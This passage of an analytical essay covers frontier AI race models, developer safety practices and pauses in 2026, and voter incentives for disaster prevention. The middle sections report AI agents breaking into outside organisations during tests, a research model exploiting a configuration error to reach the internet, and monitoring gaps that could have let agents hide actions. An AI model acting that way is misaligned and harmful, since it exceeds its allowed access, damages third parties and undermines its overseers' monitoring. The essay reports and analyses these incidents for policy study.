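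In the general version, the outcome for a given first-mover advantage depends on the risk. Firms release too early when the risk is fairly low. At higher risks they may wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other. At still higher risks competition makes no difference, because neither firm would release early even if they were cooperating. In some cases each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a fear of missing out. These cases are coordination games like the one in the second table.

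This is somewhat reassuring about the most dangerous products, but only if firms judge the risk correctly and expect to pay for enough of the harm. A delay that is too long to maximize the firms' joint profit also may not be too long for society. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would do very large harm to the public, society is usually best off if neither firm releases early.

### Close races and what firms know about each other

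Developers gain the most from cutting safety when their capabilities are close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) showed this with an early model that later work builds on. In the model, as described in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the highest performance always wins, and its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

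Suppose two teams get nothing from losing, and both know that one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could win by choosing anything below 0.5. The trailing team will keep undercutting until its own safety reaches zero, so the highest safety level at which the leader can still win is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the lead were 0.9, the chance would be 10%. If the teams were tied, both would cut safety to zero, even though a disaster is no better for them than losing.

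The teams have less reason to cut safety if they do not mind losing to a rival whose system works. How much they cut therefore depends on how hostile they are to each other, as well as on how far apart they are in the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that if the teams are hostile enough, the race becomes more dangerous when they know how capable their rivals are. Two teams that discover they are nearly level will both cut safety as far as they can, whereas teams that don't know how they compare have less reason to go so far. This result seems to support secrecy between AI companies.

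Emery and colleagues, in a preliminary draft, show that the conclusion depends on how decisive a small lead is. The original model assumes that the slightest lead guarantees victory, but real research involves luck, so a team that is slightly ahead may still lose. When a lead only improves a team's chances, they find that public knowledge is often safer than secrecy. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and cutting safety gains a team less when luck plays a larger part. Secrecy is safer only when a small lead is highly decisive.

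They also drop the assumption that all the danger comes from the winner. When part of a fixed total risk depends on the losers' safety, the race becomes more dangerous. Trailing teams cut safety the most, and every team leaves some of the safety work to the others. Each team has less reason to be careful than in the earlier two-firm example, because there a second careless firm added to the total danger, while here the teams share responsibility for a fixed total.

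### More competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

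They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

A simple example, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose two firms could race to build AGI, which has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 20. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a prize worth 10. A firm racing alone would get −2 on average (60% of 10, minus 40% of 20), so neither firm would start the race if both could get 0 by holding back. But if one firm races regardless, the other gets −8 on average by staying out and −5 by joining, because joining gives it an even chance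 of winning and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. It therefore joins.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because firms put some of them into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

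The model could also explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. Such a firm could want regulation out of self-interest but still oppose any rule that applied only to itself.

### Stopping together

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that he would prefer it and that it would be better for the world. But he added that it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange, which sounds like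 the coordination game in the second table.

The two men may have had different rivals in mind. According to *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, a news report on the session, Amodei was talking about "geopolitical adversaries" when he said an agreement would be hard to enforce, so his remark is weak evidence about whether American companies could agree among themselves. An executive also gives up nothing by saying he would stop if everyone else did. Similar statements have continued, though. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly think they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint.

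Fudenberg and Koh ask why firms might keep developing a technology when all of them would like to stop. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady pace until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears, and they keep profiting from the technology they have built.

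Each firm compares the proportional gain in its profits from developing for a little longer with the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. If another year of work would permanently raise profits by about 8%, it is worth doing at a 5% chance of destroying them, but not at a 10% chance. A firm's size does not matter, because a larger firm has more to gain and more to lose in the same proportion.

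When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, development always ends between two limits. It goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started developing, and no further than a firm would take it if it believed its rival's technology would stay at the current level. This belief is too optimistic, because a rival that is still developing will take back some of the profit. At the upper limit, even a firm that believed this would rather stop. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so neither goes on.

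In one of the paper's examples, competition makes firms accept more danger before they stop. Better technology by itself raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3. When the firms are level, it adds another 0.5 by taking market share from the rival, for a total of 0.8. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. Without competition for market share, both firms would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.3. With it, the paper's formulas put the stopping point at a hazard rate between about 0.43 and 0.8.

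They may not stop if they are slow to notice what the other has done. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If noticing takes long enough, each firm's best response to a rival that never stops is never to stop either. In a version of the model where the danger is already high enough for both firms to want a joint stop, this happens when the average delay is longer than

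(λ − α + β) / (rα).

Here λ is the hazard rate, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the firm's discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the formula with λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1. If these rates are annual, the firms could race forever only if the average detection delay were longer than 15 years, which is hard to imagine between AI companies that watch one another closely. A shorter delay is enough if the firms are less patient. If they discounted the future at 50% a year, as a company fighting for survival might, three years would be enough. Even then, racing forever is only one possible outcome, and the firms might still stop. When detection is fast, they always stop, but on average they go past the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

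Fudenberg and Koh next consider the case where each firm fears that its rival will never stop, whatever happens, and this doubt does more damage. With the same 10% discount rate and average delay of two years, the outcome depends on the probability each firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

| Belief that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
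| Between about 9% and 17% | They may stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Racing forever becomes unlikely if both are in fact willing to stop |

At a belief of 50%, the chance that two willing firms would still race forever is at most 4.4%. These thresholds are low because the example assumes an extremely dangerous technology. A less dangerous one would usually require more trust.

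Faster detection can make cooperation harder as well as easier. It encourages a firm to stop first, since a willing rival will soon follow. But a firm also loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. With a belief of about 8%, the firms can agree to stop together if the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 years. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every outcome is a race to disaster. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and racing forever is again unlikely between willing firms.

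Better monitoring may therefore not be enough to slow the race, although the problem arises only when trust is low. The model also assumes that a firm cannot restart once it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting for later work. It would probably make trust harder, because a firm would have to believe that its rival would stay stopped.

### How large could the effect be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three companies. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and making its models more capable. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. But when all the companies move faster, there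 is less time to learn how to make the technology safe, and a catastrophe at any company ruins them all.

When the companies race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut that research to 0.06% of computing power, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 5.8%. Gan also reports a 4.1% chance under a common rule, but this assumes that every company puts 25% of its computing power into safety. The comparable figure for racing companies is 53.6%, not 75%.

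The companies race because they require a much larger safety gain to justify a delay than the industry as a whole would. Under a common rule, waiting another month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is enough to offset receiving profits a month later. A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again offset the delayed profits, and another 0.5 arise because the company counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 or so arise because a company that waits is more likely to lose the prize.

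The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and then chose how strongly the contest rewards speed so that the model would produce that result. The model can therefore show how strongly the contest would have to reward speed for companies to race this fast, but it is not evidence that they do or will.

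The common rule is also slow partly because Gan leaves out customers who would benefit from better AI and has the companies discount delayed payoffs by only 3% a year. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. If the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would lower it to 3.8%.

Gan then estimates how much of the extra risk comes from the contest for the prize and how much from each company's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the neglect first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. A company that counts only a third of the danger needs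 a smaller reward to speed up. The 91% therefore should not be quoted as the contest's share of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25%.

### Where the models agree and differ

Racing in these models depends on a reward for being ahead. If a lead brought no lasting profit, the companies in Gan's model would put 0.33% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and those in Choi and colleagues' model would have no reason to release early to take the lead. Askell and colleagues questioned in 2019 whether AI has a first-mover advantage, and their doubt applies to much of the later work. Better evidence on whether early leaders keep their customers would help settle which models apply.

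The models differ more about the effect of the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources, so each new firm leaves less for the others. In Gan's model, each company brings its own computing power, and racing also gets worse as companies join. When the number of companies rises from two to four, the share of computing power they put into capability research rises from 11% to 95%, the most they can put in, and the risk they face rises from 53% to 81%. But if each company adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may do less of this research as rivals join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. In Tsoy's market, by contrast, where the risk is everyday chatbot errors, competing agencies tended to spend more on safety than was best for their industry.

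Researchers also disagree about what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a company can convincingly commit to safety. In Gan's model, when one of several evenly matched companies slows down a little, the others do so too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company is worth without it, where N is the number of companies. This always holds for two companies, but the prize must be worth more than three times the value of a company when there are three, and more than eight times when there are four. When one of Gan's three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the others go from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

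The effect of openness depends on what companies learn about each other. In Emery and colleagues' analysis, learning how capable a rival is can start a fight between firms that discover they are level. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms need to know whether a rival has stopped in order to stop safely themselves. Gan considers a more extreme case, in which every company immediately publishes its discoveries about capabilities. No company can then get ahead, and the race slows to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it also reaches foreign rivals.

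Most of these models use the companies' own preferences as the benchmark for a race. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff, and Fudenberg and Koh's lower limit is the point at which a firm facing no real competition would stop. Neither benchmark includes losses to people outside the industry. Developers that agreed to stop racing may therefore still spend too little on safety, like the single developer discussed earlier.

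## What have AI developers done when safety was costly?

A theoretical model of a race can show what a company would gain by cutting safety, but not whether companies do it. Most of the evidence on how companies behave comes from the second half of 2026, when several developers learned that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Some of those developers then delayed training or releases.

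Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves or from staff who spoke to reporters. Companies also usually act for more than one reason. A delay that looks like restraint may be meant to protect trade secrets, or the product may not have been ready to sell.

### Computing power, staff and testing time

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to study how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it, over four years, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and Fortune magazine reported that the team never came close to receiving the promised share. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams. Outsiders could not check either account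 because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power.

A similar promise would be expensive now. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A fifth of that spending would be $1.8 billion, more than twice the company's operating loss of $693 million over the same months. Even 5%, the share Gan assumes in his model of the race, would be about $450 million.

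Anthropic disclosed that it had moved dozens of technical employees to security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment (making a system follow its users' intentions and human values), and that it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If 150 people cost $1 million a year each, their pay would be about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its early 2026 rate. Anthropic probably loses more from the research they stop doing, which would have helped it finish its next model sooner.

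Some of this work serves the company as well as the public. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models and research secrets harder to steal. A stolen model could be used to hurt outsiders, but it could also help a rival catch up. Anthropic would bear most of the loss from a rival catching up, so it has good reason to pay for this security even if it ignores the harm to others.

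In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models for serious risks, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That is plausible for routine checks, but a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by late 2026 the main developers and outside groups routinely tested models before release, but he doubts that the tests have much power to stop a release. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that tests sometimes do stop one.

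The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, had outside experts grade eight companies' safety practices for its AI Safety Index of December 2025. The experts used public documents and survey answers that the institute had gathered on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. The grades cover policies and practices, and nobody knows how well they predict accidents. In 2026, systems from both of the top-graded companies broke into other organisations, although these companies may also have searched harder for such incidents than the others.

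### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will add as its models become more dangerous. The 2023 version included a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready, made when Anthropic's models were far from dangerous enough to trigger it. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, when its models were much more capable. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

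Other companies had already made their safeguards depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

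These clauses fit the coordination game described earlier, in which a company does best by matching its rival. Anthropic's clause also resembles the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team can take only as much care as its lead allows. A company gives up little by making such a promise, because the promise lapses when pausing could make the company lose the race.

There is still a serious argument for the clauses. If one careless company is enough to cause a disaster, a company that pauses alone may only change which company causes it. But pausing would have prevented a break-in by the company's own system.

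Anthropic gave investors a similar message when it prepared to go public. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same document that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in unilaterally, but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read Anthropic as claiming that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. Prospectuses tend to list every conceivable risk, so the warning alone proves little. But companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, which makes a prospectus more credible than a speech about values.

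### Delays and the incidents before them

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further break-ins by systems from Anthropic, Meta and Google. The table compares the delays companies made public in the following months with what each had disclosed about its own systems.

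| Delay made public (2026) | What the company held back | What it had disclosed about its own systems |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: some training, for two weeks | Break-in at Hugging Face (21 July) |
| 31 August | Anthropic: some training and outside hacking tests, for several weeks | Break-ins at three organisations (30 July) |
| Mid-September | Meta: release of a Muse model | Break-in at one company (5 August) |
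| Late September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model's unauthorised internet access that month |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The same, and earlier incidents |
| 26 October | Anthropic: training of its next model, for more than a month | No incident that it gave as the reason |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause. Anthropic announced its own pause 13 days later. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had previously said it would not need a pause if its safety guardrails were followed. Anthropic may have been responding to Claude's break-ins or to OpenAI's example. OpenAI's pause had also slowed Anthropic's main rival, so Anthropic would lose less ground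 by pausing.

OpenAI's second pause lasted at most 11 days. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI described the competitive cost as real. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, two days after the September incident. It had presumably planned the launch well before, but a company that pauses alone risks losing ground to releases like this.

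Outsiders could not confirm that 11 days was long enough. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the groups had not verified the fixes.

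Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more than either pause, since it had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. But businesses that let an AI system work on their files also want it to stay within their instructions, so OpenAI could have made the same decision by considering only customer demand and its own liability. Less is known about Meta's delay, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed to safety and security concerns. Meta may also have wanted more time to improve the model.

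In five of the six cases, the company announced its delay after its own systems had done something they should not have. By Anthropic's account, its October delay was an exception, and so was an earlier one. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, before the Hugging Face breach, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches quotes the post and notes that he wrote it months after the fact. The size of the lost lead is his own estimate, and a company short of computing power loses less by holding back a product it would struggle to supply.

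The break-ins did so little damage that the companies' fear of having to pay for it can hardly explain the delays. The companies may have feared what would come next, such as lost customers, resignations or new laws. Or they may have learned that their systems were more dangerous than they had thought. In the benchmark, the first explanation means a higher h, the harm the company bears, and the second means a higher estimate of p, the probability of an accident. Both lead a company to take more care, so the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

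Some evidence supports the second explanation. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past test runs, and it announced them nine days after OpenAI announced its own. The earliest of them had happened in April. Google's systems broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Evidence of danger therefore existed for months before the public heard of it. The companies may have had little reason to look for bad news, though staff at Anthropic may not have suspected anything was wrong.

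### Calls for everyone to slow down

Many people who build frontier models say that competition keeps their employers from slowing down. 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. It says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's official accounts posted messages of support, according to Fist and Khan, who work on technology policy.

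The employees gave up little by signing, because the statement included no demands on their employers. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of what they believe than of what they would sacrifice. Their beliefs are still informative, since they can see how their companies decide between speed and caution.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic could in principle pay for that much damage. It was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If courts would hold it liable, it had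 a strong financial reason to keep its own systems from causing such a disaster, whatever its rivals did.

He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic unilaterally committed to only the first step, which slows a company much less than a limit on its pace would.

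*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the leaders of the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the idea, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports both replies. Musk's version would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents that carried it out ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's delay as a decision the company had made by itself.

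Critics saw a commercial motive in the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. A leading developer gains if all developers slow down and keep their positions. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that the proposals would protect all established developers from newcomers.

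The list of supporters helps a little in judging these explanations. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI to be well ahead of everyone else, yet Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the essay. A wish to preserve the leader's position would not explain their support, but a wish to keep out newcomers might, since all four companies would benefit. Sincere worry would also explain it, as would the fact that supporting an essay requires no sacrifice.

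### What Anthropic did alone

On November 30, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had gone further by delaying the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

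The loss in sales is harder to estimate. At the average rate of early 2026, Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised revenue by a quarter, the delay would cost about $0.9 billion, plus any revenue lost from customers who switched permanently to a rival. Anthropic's existing business continued, and it released updated versions of its two top models on 9 November, though it held back the general release of some newer ones while it improved its safeguards.

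Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will be able to check when training starts. Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the model from theft. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of roughly $90 billion. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward safety, though it does count against the idea that they punish every delay. Investors had been able to read about the delay for a month, so it should not have surprised them. An index provider was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Even if investors were reacting to the delay, they may have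 valued the caution itself or seen a company in a strong enough position to wait.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, with an exemption for safety research. He wants the law to require all developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is thus about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Race models predict a gap like this, although Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and might have started small even without rivals.

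Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that competition can improve safety. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with this account. However, Amodei has an interest in the conclusion, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Companies may also find it easier to match a rival's promise than to carry it out. Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

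Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Such departures put the company under the kind of pressure discussed earlier, and the November measures addressed some of the researchers' complaints.

### How the predictions held up

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without an agreement, for up to six weeks. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, neither would have done so until something forced its rivals to slow down too. The record fits better with a milder model in which companies accept short delays alone but longer ones only if their rivals also delay. This model also explains why their written promises came to depend on what rivals do. The record fits less well with the prediction that one company's pause leads others to pause. Anthropic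 paused soon after OpenAI in August, but it had its own break-ins to deal with.

These events do not test the argument about companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, because no incident came close to exhausting a developer's assets. They also do not rule out that developers are sometimes too cautious. If OpenAI shelved a model that would have been safe and useful, its customers will never know what they missed, and nobody will report it as an incident.

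This evidence can't show whether the companies did enough. If a six-week delay costs a developer and its customers $10 billion in total, and an accident would do $5 trillion of harm, the delay must lower the probability of the accident by at least 0.2 percentage points to meet the benchmark. Nobody has measured that reduction for any of the delays in 2026, and informed people disagree widely about it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, six weeks is far too little, even though the delay may have halved Anthropic's lead.

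## Do voters reward politicians who prevent disasters?

Many people who build frontier models want governments to impose the restraint that their employers will not adopt alone. Whether a democratic government does so depends partly on whether restraint wins votes. A politician who sends money after a flood can point to the families who received it, but voters can't see the damage that a politician's levee prevented and have to work it out for themselves.

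### The cost of learning and the price of a mistake

Most voters have little reason to do that work, an idea known as rational ignorance that the economist Anthony Downs set out in 1957. Let p be the chance that a single vote decides the election, B the benefit to the voter of getting the better candidate, and g the amount by which studying an issue raises the voter's chance of picking that candidate. Studying is then worth p × g × B to the voter.

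In the earlier example, p was one in ten million and B was $10,000. Suppose that 20 hours of reading about AI policy would raise the voter's chance of choosing well from 50% to 75%, so that g is 0.25. The reading is then worth a fortieth of a cent to the voter. If the voter's time is worth $20 an hour, the reading costs $400, or 1.6 million times as much. Even if the voter's own life depended on the election, and the voter valued that life at $10 million, the figure US agencies use, the reading would be worth only 25 cents.

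The answer changes for someone who cares a little about other people. If all 340 million Americans would gain $10,000 each, the total is $3.4 trillion. A voter who gives strangers' gains 1% of the weight of their own counts this as $34 billion, which makes the 20 hours of reading worth $850. The reading is worth the time at any weight above about 0.5%. Purely selfish people would have no reason to vote, so those who turn out probably care about others at least a little. But to have a reason to read, they also have to believe that it would help them choose. On AI, where the experts disagree, 20 hours might improve the chance of choosing well by only 2 percentage points, which would make them worth $68 at the same 1% weight.

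Bryan Caplan makes a stronger version of the argument in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), which focuses more on mistakes people find comforting than on gaps in their knowledge. Someone may find it comforting to think that AI is reliable. If they are deciding whether to let an AI system manage their savings, that belief could cost them thousands of dollars, so they have reason to check it. When they vote, the same mistake costs them a fraction of a cent. Someone who resents technology companies may instead find it more satisfying to believe that AI is dangerous.

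### Mistakes that cancel out

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, review the research behind a more hopeful view, that an electorate can be competent even when its individual voters are ignorant. Voters who know nothing about flood control can take cues from a newspaper, party or union that understands it, and candidates have an incentive to tell voters what a rival has neglected. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out in a large electorate.

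Suppose that in an electorate of one million, 2% of voters know which candidate is better and the rest vote at random. The better candidate gets 20,000 informed votes and about half of the other 980,000, or roughly 510,000 in total. Chance would typically move this total by about 500 votes, so the better candidate is almost certain to win. But if 52% of the uninformed voters choose the worse candidate, the better one gets 490,400 votes and loses. Uninformed votes therefore roughly cancel out when voters are ignorant in the way Downs described, but not when many of them share the comfortable beliefs that Caplan described.

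Cues help voters only when the adviser knows the answer and has no reason to mislead. Voters who look for guidance on AI will find company executives, former employees and politicians who contradict one another. To see how well voters do in practice, researchers need a policy whose benefits they can measure and compare with how much voters reward it.

### Floods, hurricanes and votes

Healy and Malhotra found such a policy in American disaster spending. They combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and a database of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires. They counted spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, as relief, and spending beforehand, such as flood control, as preparedness. They followed each county over time, after removing nationwide swings for or against the president's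 party.

Voters rewarded relief spending. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and even the top of the 95% range was only about 15% of the estimated effect of relief, which rules out a reward of similar size.

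Federal spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year, and the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding fire department grants that were mostly a response to terrorism. Counties that had supported the president's party more strongly also received more relief.

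Healy and Malhotra next estimated how much each dollar spent on preparedness had saved. When preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the following cycle was 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million. The extra 1% of spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 in a single cycle. Because levees and similar works last longer than one cycle, they put the total saving at about $15 per dollar spent, after allowing for 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear.

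The $15 figure is rough, since the standard error of the 0.105% estimate implies a range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average over projects that the government chose to pay for, and if it chose the most urgent ones, the next project would save less. *Ancestry diversity and investment in hazard mitigation* (2021) cites American studies that found savings of between $1.15 and $7 per federal dollar, including Healy and Malhotra's single-cycle figure. The government under-provides mitigation if the next dollar would save more than it costs. That is very probably true if the average dollar saves $15, but it may not be if the average is $1.15, and voters would then be right not to ask for more.

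The study also checked several possible reasons for the voters' behaviour.

| Possible reason | What Healy and Malhotra checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
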